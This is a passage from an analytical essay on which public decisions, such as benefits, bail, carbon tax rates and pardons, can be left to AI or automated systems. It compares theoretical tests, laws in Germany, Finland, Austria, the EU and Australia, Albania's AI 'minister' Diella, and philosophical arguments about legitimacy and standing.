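Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies within the year. Using 3,305 variables, mostly from insurance claims, they predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested the predictions on 32,695 people. They then simulated reassigning the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk. Across Medicare this would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year to people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have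 survived. The model can estimate these numbers, but someone still has to decide whether avoiding one futile operation justifies making three or four people wait in pain.

"Prediction Policy Problems" also lists bail as a prediction problem, since the judge's decision depends on how likely the defendant is to commit a crime. But a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released, while a person who takes an umbrella still finds out whether it rained. The judge can also release the defendant under supervision, and whether supervision would work is a causal question.

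In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that governments face many umbrella problems, in which one can find the best action without knowing about causes. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages on systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, and say they found none. They imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives a licence to anyone who passes a driving test and whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. Officials can check the forecasts against accident records within a year. But families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and the licences change the behaviour the model was predicting, because teenagers who pass take more risks once the state has told them they are safe.

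Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone choose what to do. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite a study that found Wisconsin's system for warning schools about pupils at risk of dropping out had little or no effect on how the pupils did. A teacher who knows that a pupil may drop out still has to work out what would make him stay. Liu, Raji and colleagues conclude that governments should evaluate such a system as a policy change, by what happens to people after its introduction, and not by its accuracy alone.

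### The cost of rules and standards

A government can also ask how much it costs to have someone judge each case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create, because whoever writes them has to settle in advance what a standard leaves open. Standards usually cost more to use, because officials and people trying to obey the law have to work out what the standard requires each time.

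Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 0.1 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 2 hours to apply. For *n* cases the rule is cheaper if

1,000 + 0.1*n* < 100 + 2*n*,

which is true above about 474 cases. With 100 cases the rule takes 1,010 hours and the standard 300. With 10,000 cases the rule takes 2,000 hours and the standard 20,100.

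This calculation leaves out mistakes. Suppose the rule gets one case in twenty wrong that officials applying the standard would get right, and each mistake does as much harm as 20 hours of lost work. That adds the equivalent of an hour's work to the average case under the rule, so the rule is better only above 1,000 cases. If each mistake does twice as much harm, the rule is never better. A large caseload is therefore a good reason to replace judgment with rules only if the mistakes are rare or mild.

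AI agents could change the comparison. If an agent applied the standard in 0.1 hours, as quickly as a clerk applies the rule, the standard would cost the office less for any number of cases, and the office would have no financial reason to write a rule. Claimants might still want one. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with a rule because they can find out more easily what it requires before they act. A claimant can follow a rule to report her earnings within ten days, but under a standard she has to guess what an agent will later consider reasonable.

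### Conditions from administrative law

American administrative law deals with a similar problem, because Congress delegates power to agencies that know more about their subjects than it does and may drift from the purposes it gave them. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) uses this law to develop criteria for delegating decisions to AI. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has to be explicit if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. The agency has to consider the evidence, give its true reasons rather than plausible ones it thought of afterwards, and let the people affected take part. Caputo was writing about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the level of risk at which a company must test its models more thoroughly, and he called his analysis preliminary. But a government could apply the same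 criteria to automated decisions about benefits or permits.

A decision that fails these conditions today may pass once parliament writes a better mandate. How many decisions the conditions exclude depends on how strictly they are enforced. American courts have accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935. The requirement that reasons be true is stricter, and a language model that writes plausible reasons may not meet it.

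In a later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo sorts agencies' work into three types. Decisions on benefits, licences and permits apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of people, and he expects AI to help most with these. Technical rules, such as air quality standards, combine scientific evidence with policy choices, and he wants AI to make the experts' reasoning behind them easier to check. Other decisions require weighing one value against another, such as lower emissions against economic output. He thinks AI should show who would win and lose under each of these options but not choose between them. Presenting an AI system's answer as settling such a question would risk "values laundering", in which a choice of values passes for a neutral result.

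The carbon tax shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will cause damage costing 1,000 in a hundred years, and that a model sets the tax at the present value of that damage. The tax is 370 if the model discounts future damage by 1% a year, and 52 if the rate is 3%. Economists can justify part of a discount rate by forecasting how much richer people will become, but another part depends on how much the living owe to people not yet born. A minister who sees only the 52 may not realise that a programmer has already taken a position on how much is owed.

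People who treat a language model's answers as neutral information may likewise adopt values from its training without knowing it, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns.

### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people have only so much judgment to use in a given period, and that tiredness and overload reduce it. They describe a military commander who can still think properly about every threat she faces, but could not if the enemy opened another front. She might then let a system launch interceptors against incoming missiles and save her attention for other decisions. In their view, she should first try simpler, predictable systems and her own subordinates, and should not use an opaque system unless she has some understanding of how it works.

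Communities limit their deliberation in a similar way. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), a paper on who should choose science's questions, observes that full deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, so legislatures and other bodies reserve it for decisions that are important enough.

Suppose a benefits official has forty files and can think carefully about ten. A program that handled the other thirty might well produce better decisions than an exhausted official who rushed through all forty. But someone has to choose the ten, and a program that selected files by their unusual features could miss the woman who received three months' wages at once, because her case looks ordinary until somebody asks her employer. The government may also have caused the shortage itself, since it could hire more officials, while a commander under attack does not have that option.

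### Five decisions compared

The table applies each test to the five decisions. "Machine" means a system could decide, and "person" means the decision should stay with people. Most entries apply an author's criteria to decisions the author did not discuss.

| Test | Car registration | Disability benefit | Bail | Carbon tax rate | Pardon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed or not | Machine | Machine for ordinary claims | Mixed | Person | Person |
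| Technical or political | Machine | Disputed | Disputed | Person | Person |
| Means or goals | Machine | Machine | Machine only if the law ranks safety against liberty | Machine can advise once there is a target | Person |
| Checkable prediction | No prediction needed | Person | Disputed | Person | Person |
| Rule or standard | Rule | Rule, unless mistakes are costly | Rule, unless mistakes are costly | Does not apply | Standard |
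| Administrative law | Machine | Machine, with reasons and a hearing | Machine, with reasons and a hearing | Person | Person |
| Trade-off between values | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Limited judgment | Machine | Machine if officials are overloaded | Machine as a last resort | Person | Person |

Under almost every test, a machine can handle car registration but a person should decide pardons. This is weak evidence that the tests work, because most people would reach the same answer without a test. The prediction test doesn't cover registration, since the clerk has nothing to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues designed that test to find new uses for machine learning, and ordinary code has handled tasks like registration for decades.

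The tests conflict most over disability benefits and bail, where a government might most want guidance. Offices decide disability claims in large numbers under a written procedure, so the tests of routine and cost favour a machine. The prediction test favours a person, because once the office pays a claimant, nobody can observe whether she would have found work without the benefit. For bail, the large number of cases favours a rule, but the conflict between the defendant's liberty and other people's safety favours a person.

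The tests can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they assess different things. Simon's test measures how familiar an organisation is with a decision, Kaplow's comparison measures cost, and Caputo's criteria concern who authorised the decision and on what terms. A government that relies on one of them has already decided which of these considerations matters most. It also can't count the rows and follow the majority, because several of the tests give weight to the same feature, a large number of similar cases.

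### Disputes about what is technical

Some entries marked "disputed" cannot be resolved by looking more closely at the decision. In 2017 New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a system in which judges consult a risk score. Californians voted down a similar plan, Proposition 25, in 2020. Liu and colleagues report that advocacy groups there had objected to inaccurate and biased scores. Predicting who will return to court would be much the same statistical task in both states, but they made different political choices about whether such a prediction should help decide who stays in jail.

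Disability benefit decisions can require judgment, even though they look more technical. Caputo places them among the decisions that leave officials little discretion, because the official asks whether a medical condition fits a legal definition. But two doctors can agree on how badly a claimant's back hurts and still disagree about whether she could work at a desk, or whether it matters that the nearest desk job is two hours away. A legislature can make the decision more technical by answering such questions in advance, but it then takes a position on how much society may expect of people in pain.

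Even car registration could become political. Suppose parliament decides that nobody with unpaid fines may register a car. A program can check for fines as easily as it checks for insurance. Some people will call the change sensible enforcement, and others will say it stops poor people from driving to the jobs they need to pay the fines. The office now has to defend a policy on debt, even though the clerk's task has hardly changed.

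When a minister calls a decision technical, opponents find it harder to demand a debate about it. Governments therefore have a reason to describe contested choices as technical, and opponents have one to call almost anything political. Neither label establishes how much judgment the decision needs, so whoever classifies it should have to give reasons that others can challenge.

Most of the tests classify a whole decision at once, which is part of the difficulty. Surveys suggest that people prefer to divide the work. For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans how much help they wanted from AI with 100 tasks, ranging from cleaning a house to breaking up with a partner. On average, respondents preferred full automation for none of the tasks, and most often wanted a person to lead with AI assisting. Only about ten people rated each task, and AI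 was much weaker then. In a newer study of AI agents, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much of the work an agent should do and who should have authority over important decisions.

Governments can divide decisions in the same way. Before parliament votes on the carbon tax, a model could estimate emissions, prices and household costs at a dozen tax rates, and show how each estimate changes with the discount rate. For a disability benefit, a system could collect the medical records and grant the clearest claims, while an official examines the others and makes any refusal. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a clear claim, but an official would at least review any claim the system wrongly left out of that group.

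## Where the law allows a machine to decide alone

An office that wants a program to grant or refuse disability benefits needs to know whether the program's decisions will be valid. Competing theories of judgment cannot settle that, and several legislatures have therefore written tests into law. Most of these tests apply only to fully automated decisions, so an office can often avoid them by having an official sign whatever the program proposes.

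### Section 35a in Germany

Section 35a, added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, German text).

An administrative act is a binding decision about a particular case, such as a permit or a demand for payment. "Entirely" means that no person takes part. The section does not cover programs that only prepare a decision or propose an outcome, and German law puts few obstacles in their way, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany*, a survey of the country's rules.

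The legal provision has to cover the particular kind of decision. An office cannot give itself permission, because the drafters wanted the legislature to choose which procedures suit a machine. The section also serves as a warning to the legislature to choose carefully, but it does not bind the legislature, which could pass a later statute letting a machine use discretion in one field. That statute would take precedence.

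Discretion has its usual legal meaning here. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is an official's freedom to decide, largely without court review, whether an open-ended legal term fits the facts. German courts recognise this margin only in special situations, such as the marking of an oral exam, which no judge can hold again. Otherwise, the court's assessment replaces the official's. If an office closes a business because the owner is "unreliable", for example, the court decides for itself whether he is.

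Few kinds of decision have become fully automatic under these conditions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which households pay at a flat rate. Statutes on batteries, electrical equipment and federal employees' travel expenses contain similar permissions. Some scholars also count traffic lights, because in German law a red light is an official order to stop.

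The same reform also requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would have missed. If the benefits claimant writes that a clerk misinformed her, the office cannot ignore this just because its form has no field for it.

An office that automates a decision without permission acts unlawfully, but the decision usually stands unless someone challenges it. Automating a discretionary decision is more serious because nobody has exercised the discretion, and the decision may be void from the start.

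### Three hard cases

Suppose a law requires an office to refuse a street market if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. Once the term applies, the office must refuse, and a court can fully review how the office applied the term, so the office has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. But someone still has to weigh the traders' income against the residents' sleep. Some German scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding such terms from automation too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer have some sympathy with this reading but find no support for it in the section's legislative history. Without such an exclusion, the legislature could also let a machine decide whether a claimant "could reasonably have known" about an overpayment.

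In 2017 this gap hardly mattered, because nobody knew how to program a machine to identify a prevailing public interest. Language models can now attempt this, so the main remaining protection is the legislature's power to withhold permission.

Discretion can also shrink until only one lawful outcome remains. A building inspector who *may* close an unsafe house has to close it if the only staircase is about to collapse and families live upstairs. Some scholars think a machine could lawfully issue the order then. But someone first has to rule out alternatives, such as propping up the staircase overnight. A program can do this only if somebody has described the situation in advance, or if the program makes the kind of assessment that the law was meant to keep from machines.

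Internal guidelines are the third difficulty. A ministry might instruct its offices to let everyone who owes less than 500 pay in twelve instalments. Because an authority has to treat like cases alike, the guideline leaves each official little discretion, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call automation here a borderline case. Under German law, officials should still depart from a guideline when a case is unusual, for example when the debtor is dying and wants to settle her affairs this month. A program could apply the guideline to thousands of ordinary debtors without harm, but it would need a way to pass unusual cases like hers to a person.

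### Asking about the case instead

German tax offices work under a different test, which lets them assess tax entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The code for welfare benefits has nearly the same wording. This test depends on the facts of each case, while the one in section 35a depends on the powers that the law gives the office. An employee with one salary and the usual deductions gets an automatic assessment, but an official may review the return of a neighbour who claims a houseboat as his office.

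A return reaches an official only if a risk-management program finds something odd, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for a person by filling in a special section of the form. The special section matters because, for most returns, a machine uses secret criteria to decide whether a person needs to look. It would help the woman who received three months' wages at once, whose file looks ordinary. But the welfare code, which would apply to her, does not specify how a claimant should make such a request.

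Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that this wording can adapt to technical progress. That is convenient for governments, but an office could expand its use of automation every time it bought better software, without a new vote in parliament.

Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the limit on discretion. Authorities must instead check regularly that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that people can easily find. The law thus regulates how automated systems work more than which decisions they may make. Regular checks could reveal that a program refuses too many applicants from one district, but are less likely to reveal that it got one applicant's circumstances wrong.

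### Finland and Austria

In 2019 Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration had been making automated decisions without a proper legal basis. General rules for such decisions followed in May 2023. Under section 53e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could decide that a disability claimant's back problem prevents her from working, and a program could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

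The authority itself determines what requires such consideration. It must do so in advance and write the processing rules the program will follow, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data. It must also adopt a formal decision before it starts using the program. A person who disagrees with the outcome must be able to ask for a correction free of charge, and a human official must handle the request. The authority need not offer this if it granted what the applicant asked for.

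Finland's wording addresses judgment more directly than Germany's, because it makes automation depend on whether a case needs individual thought. But the office that saves money by automating also decides which cases need that thought. An office that has never noticed a problem with late wages will write a rule without an exception for them, and running the program will not reveal the problem.

Austria currently requires a human official to approve every written decision, even when a machine produces thousands of them. This is stricter than its constitution requires. In 1987 the Constitutional Court accepted "computer decisions", as they were then called, and held that a decision need not be traceable to a particular person's will, as long as the authority has a "determining influence" on the process.

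A ministerial draft of March 2026 would use this freedom. The highest authority in each field, such as a minister, would list the matters that a machine may decide, after considering how complicated the facts and legal questions are and what current technology can do. According to the draft's official notes, the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, neither discretion nor a margin of assessment would by itself rule a matter out. An authority might, for instance, fix in advance how it will use its latitude, which German scholars treat as a borderline case but which the draft would make an ordinary route to automation.

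The notes also explain how an authority could keep its determining influence. With coded rules, an official may only need to approve the program, because it fixes every outcome in advance. For a system that learns from data, the authority would need enough information to predict the results, and documented tests before use. The system generally could not keep changing itself. If the law changed, someone would have to approve and test the adapted version again.

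People could refuse automation at the start of a case. Anyone who missed that chance could object to the decision without giving a reason. The objection would cancel the decision and require a human official to make a new one. This is more generous than a right to appeal on stated grounds, because a claimant often cannot tell what the machine got wrong.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in all three countries. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person explicitly consents, and decisions that EU or national law authorises, and governments mostly rely on this third exception.

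The article does not distinguish between decisions by how much judgment they take. A parking fine and the removal of a child from her parents both have legal effects, and a statute can authorise a machine to make either decision if it includes "suitable measures" to protect the person. When the automation is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to state her view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. According to the Austrian notes, there is doubt about whether this minimum also applies when a statute authorises the automation. The rules are stricter for health data. A program could decide a disability claim from medical records only with the claimant's explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

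The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule if someone else made the final decision. Schufa, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked about her score, Schufa said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people might be unable to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and Schufa would not be treated as having made a decision.

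By the same reasoning, a benefits office would be making automated decisions if its staff stopped payments almost every time a fraud score passed the threshold, even if an official signed each letter. The court did not specify how closely people have to follow a score. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that the ruling weakens legal protection, because it is harder to prove how much a score influenced an official than to establish whether an official took part. That is a real drawback, but the older reading gave people no protection when an official signed every letter.

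In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, which was still under negotiation in 2026. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, instead of granting a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. Little would change for public offices, since the exception for decisions authorised by law would remain.

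### Whether a decision needs a mind

Australian courts have considered the more basic question of whether a machine's output is a decision at all. A taxpayer named Pintarich received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt. An official had typed details into a template and had not checked the finished letter. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he owed more. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that no decision had been made, because no authorised officer had gone through the necessary mental process (Huggins 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). Hall & Wilcox's *The adequacy of judicial review* sets out the majority's two requirements, a mental process of deliberation or analysis and an outward expression of it.

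The ruling released the tax office from its own letter, although it sounds like a defence of human judgment. It may also give agencies a reason to automate, because a court may be unable to review what a machine does alone if nothing counts as a decision until a person has thought about it. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) calls this a "perverse incentive". The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now make decisions.

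Parliament usually solves the problem with a statute that allows a computer to decide and treats the result as the decision of a minister or senior official, who may never have heard of the case. By 2024 there were 46 such provisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation, requires this kind of express authority. It tells agencies to seek legal advice before automating decisions that involve judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts". It also warns that Senate committees will look for programs that apply fixed criteria inflexibly where the law calls for a decision on the merits of each case.

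A law of August 2026 nevertheless openly allows such automation in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill let the agency's chief executive arrange for programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form a "state of mind". Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They objected that the minister could extend automation to further decisions without a new act, and that the bill limited people's rights to a review. They proposed barring machines from exercising discretion unless this would clearly benefit the person.

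The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the purpose more modestly, as using computers for tasks such as processing claims and payments. It lists one amendment on automation, a duty to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the later Senate amendments, lists none on automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026).

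Other Australian politicians want to move in the opposite direction. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July the government gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. In September the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgments, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). New Zealand's government was more cautious when it extended automation in the welfare system in May. Its minister promised to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026).

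### Judgment or review

Section 35a is a poor guide to which decisions need judgment. It prevents a program from offering every debtor the same twelve instalments, but it would let a legislature automate the harder question of what a claimant could reasonably have known.

The section's limit on automated decisions corresponds to how far a court can review the result. This makes sense because when a judge can decide the whole question again, a person can still judge the case after the machine has finished. When officials have discretion, the judge mostly checks whether they considered the right things and stayed within the law. If a machine exercised that discretion, nobody may ever have considered the case, and the court cannot make up for that.

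The argument holds only for people who go to court. Suppose a program sends out 10,000 payment demands, 500 of them wrong, and one in ten of the people who receive a wrong demand goes to court. The court can correct those 50 cases, but the other 450 people pay money they do not owe. Finland's free correction and Austria's proposed objection make a challenge cheaper, so more people would probably bring one, but people who assume the demand is correct will not.

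Australia's mental-process test isn't much better at identifying judgment, though it seems closer to doing so, because an official who glances at a screen and clicks "approve" has a mental process of some kind. The law also creates decisions that nobody has thought about. Under the Australian amendments, if the disability agency has not answered a request to reassess someone's support within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused so that the person can seek a review. German law treats some applications as approved when the office does not respond. Both legislatures cared more about giving people an outcome they could act on than about whether anyone had deliberated. Huggins (2021) notes that existing law can still be awkward to apply to machines, because the rule against biased decision-makers does not easily fit the new kinds of bias in opaque systems.

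Most of these tests would permit more automation as machines improved or as legislatures became more willing to trust them. In one exception that does not depend on the technology, the Austrian draft would keep fully automated decisions out of the administrative courts, where its notes say humans should make every decision.

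## The view that some decisions must stay with people however good the machine

Suppose a benefits office installs a system that decides claims as well as its best official. It correctly treats one woman's payment as three months' wages, takes account of what the clerk told her on the telephone, and gives the true reasons for its decision. Many objections to automation would no longer apply, because they depend on the machine getting cases wrong. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object, because they think skill does not confer standing, the right to make a decision that binds someone else. For example, a stranger may know better than a couple which school would suit their child, but is not entitled to enrol the child there.

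Imagining such a system also helps sort the objections. Many people who say a human must decide are worried about mistakes or secrecy, and a good enough machine would satisfy them.

### Power that needs permission

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over other people must be justified in three respects: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. Good results satisfy only the first requirement. He bases the third partly on collective self-determination, the interest that members of a community have in shaping the terms on which they live together. An accountant who takes over his neighbour's bank account without asking wrongs her even if he doubles her savings. Similarly, a company that began setting a country's benefit rates without permission would wrong its citizens even if the rates were ideal.

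This argument holds even if the system is perfect, but it applies to unauthorised power of every kind. A machine that parliament has properly authorised might pass Lazar's test, which a general who seizes a government fails. To show that these decisions must stay with people, one would also have to show that nobody can give a machine authority.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar adds that citizens must be able to find out whether officials are using power properly, so governments owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected. This counts heavily against systems that nobody can interpret. But a system that gave true reasons that people could understand would meet the objection.

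In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher makes a related argument about government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy". He starts from the old case for rule by experts, which holds that if some laws are better than others and some people know which, those people should apparently rule. The political philosopher David Estlund had replied to such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher thinks algorithms make the problem worse, because their reasoning may be too complicated for people to follow, and a public decision loses legitimacy if people can neither understand it nor take part in it. He considers several remedies, such as human review and giving citizens their own algorithms, but doubts that any would be enough.

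His point about understanding is again about opacity. If voters can follow the reasons for a carbon tax, it matters little to their understanding that a machine worked them out, and an economist's model may baffle them just as much. His point about participation is harder to answer, because someone who reads a clear explanation of a finished decision has had no say in it.

### Someone to dismiss

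In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI-generated figure called Diella as minister for public procurement. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government had given no details of human oversight. Rama was trying to solve a serious problem, favouritism in what he called "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody. He said that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest, perhaps the programmer, if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud.

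Rama soon described the job more narrowly. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. It also reports that anti-corruption prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. In October 2026 the economy minister still described the use of AI in public procurement as about to start, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Diella has, however, presented a procurement reform in a video message, which 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers.

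Albania therefore offers no evidence about how well an AI minister would award contracts. The arrests do show that many other people can still come under suspicion after the person who signs contracts is replaced. The president's decree had also partly answered the opposition's question by making Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* suggests that the appointment might still protect the state politically by putting a supposedly incorruptible figure where people trust the government least.

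If Diella picked the best bid every time, there would be no mistakes to punish or prevent, but there would still be a reason to hold ministers to account. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill even if it never fails. Citizens who could not remove an excellent machine would be in a similar position.

This is a strong argument for being able to remove the machine, but not for having a person make each decision. A parliament that can switch off a procurement system by a simple majority has more control over it than over a judge appointed for life. But parliament only has this control in practice if people can still do the system's work. If the ministry has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a bid, parliament can vote to remove the system, but no one will be able to replace it.

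### Being judged by another person

Some lawyers think that the individual, as well as the public, has a claim to a human decision-maker. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. Accuracy does not, because machines may be more accurate than officials. Nor does people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, because officials often give them little of either and an agency can let them submit evidence to an automated process. Huq rejects the complaint that machines treat people as members of groups, since officials generalise as well. He also does not think that harm to society at large supports a general right. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of accuracy, privacy and equal treatment enforceable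 in court.

Huq's case is persuasive for most benefit claims. A claimant who wants a person to look at her file usually hopes that the person will notice something, and the imagined system would notice it too.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant. A machine can't go to prison, so it doesn't meet this condition, even if its verdicts are flawless.

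In practice, the roles are harder to reverse than this suggests. A well-paid judge is unlikely to face a charge of stealing food, and citizens decide asylum claims that they will never need to make. It is also unclear how much the relation is worth to someone it harms. A defendant wrongly convicted by his equals may wish a more accurate machine had tried him. If the right exists for his benefit, he should be able to waive it, much as Austria's proposed rules would let people choose whether to object to an automated decision.

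The argument is more convincing for decisions that express something on behalf of the community. A criminal sentence sets the offender's time in prison and also condemns what he did. A pardon expresses mercy, and a state's apology to people it has wronged expresses regret. A machine might choose the ideal sentence or draft a perfect apology, but the victims want to hear the apology from somebody who can regret what happened. A president could use a machine's draft, provided she had thought about it and meant it. Relatively few public decisions are of this sort, and reclaiming an overpayment probably isn't one of them.

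### Lotteries, assemblies and an ideal lawmaker

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to replace elected parliaments with assemblies chosen by lot, each responsible for a single subject such as farming or tax. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) argues that voters reasonably don't spend their time studying policy, so elected officials escape scrutiny and powerful interests can easily capture them. In the version described in Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a federal lottery would pick 3,000 people a year and divide them among twenty assemblies of 450 members. Bribing a member would be a poor investment, because each has little influence and soon leaves.

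Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that this reasoning would also justify government by AI. Guerrero's assemblies are supposed to respond better to what the public wants and to produce better policy. Slater imagines an AI system, which he calls Landru, that does both better still. It follows everyone's opinions through surveys and social media, weighs them equally and changes policy at once. Politicians at first copy its proposals, and voters later abolish the role of politician by referendum. If responsiveness and good policy were all that mattered, Landru should govern, though Slater acknowledges that Guerrero never says they are.

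Slater thinks Landru lacks authorisation. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant arranges meetings and orders furniture without being asked. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have made the same requests. Slater relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, which requires people to decide for themselves what is valuable and to be responsible for how their lives go. He extends this to societies, arguing that a society governs itself only if its members bring about its important decisions. Guerrero's assemblies also fail this test, because everyone outside them has lost their say.

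Slater's argument holds even if Landru is flawless, but it has a weakness in the step from persons to societies. Someone who chooses her own career shapes her life, whereas someone who votes with the losing side in an electorate of forty million has shaped very little and has to live under a policy she opposed. Defenders of self-government have to explain why it is valuable to her. They can answer that she had the same vote as everybody else and may persuade others before the next election. Under Landru, she would have an equal influence on its calculations but no one to persuade. Farrell and Han (2025) point out in *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on using AI to improve or replace democratic institutions often rests on strong, unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Slater's example relies on one of them, that the public has wishes a system can read before people have argued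 about them.

Slater does not want to ban AI from making policy. A system could draft a law and explain it, and the public could then vote, as Irish voters did on abortion after a citizens' assembly had considered the question. He requires such votes to be regular, because one decision isn't enough to make a society self-governing. He also wants the public to have access to the reasons for each policy, though it is enough if some people can understand them and explain them to the rest.

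### Consent and the bodies that already decide

Slater asks whether a vote every fifty years on keeping Landru would be enough. He doesn't say exactly what would be enough, but he requires more than occasional votes. The wider question is whether people can authorise a machine simply by agreeing to it.

John Locke wrote in 1689 that a legislature may not hand over its power to make laws, because the people authorized it to make laws, not to make legislators. On this view a parliament couldn't install a ruling computer like Star Trek's Landru, but the people themselves perhaps could. Even the people's power has limits, though. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, and a vote that can never be reversed would similarly bind people who were children at the time or not yet born.

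Other forms of consent are weaker. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes explicit consent from tacit consent, which people give by going along with an arrangement, and hypothetical consent, which reasonable people would give under fair conditions. A woman who applies for benefits on the only website that accepts applications has tacitly agreed to very little. Hypothetical consent is easier to establish, because reasonable people might agree to a system that decides better than officials. But the argument then depends again on the system's quality, and people who care about standing would say that nobody has actually asked them. Chung and Schiff find that the current use of AI in government falls short of the standards of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Much of the shortfall they describe comes from opacity, unfairness and weak accountability,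 which better systems and laws could reduce.

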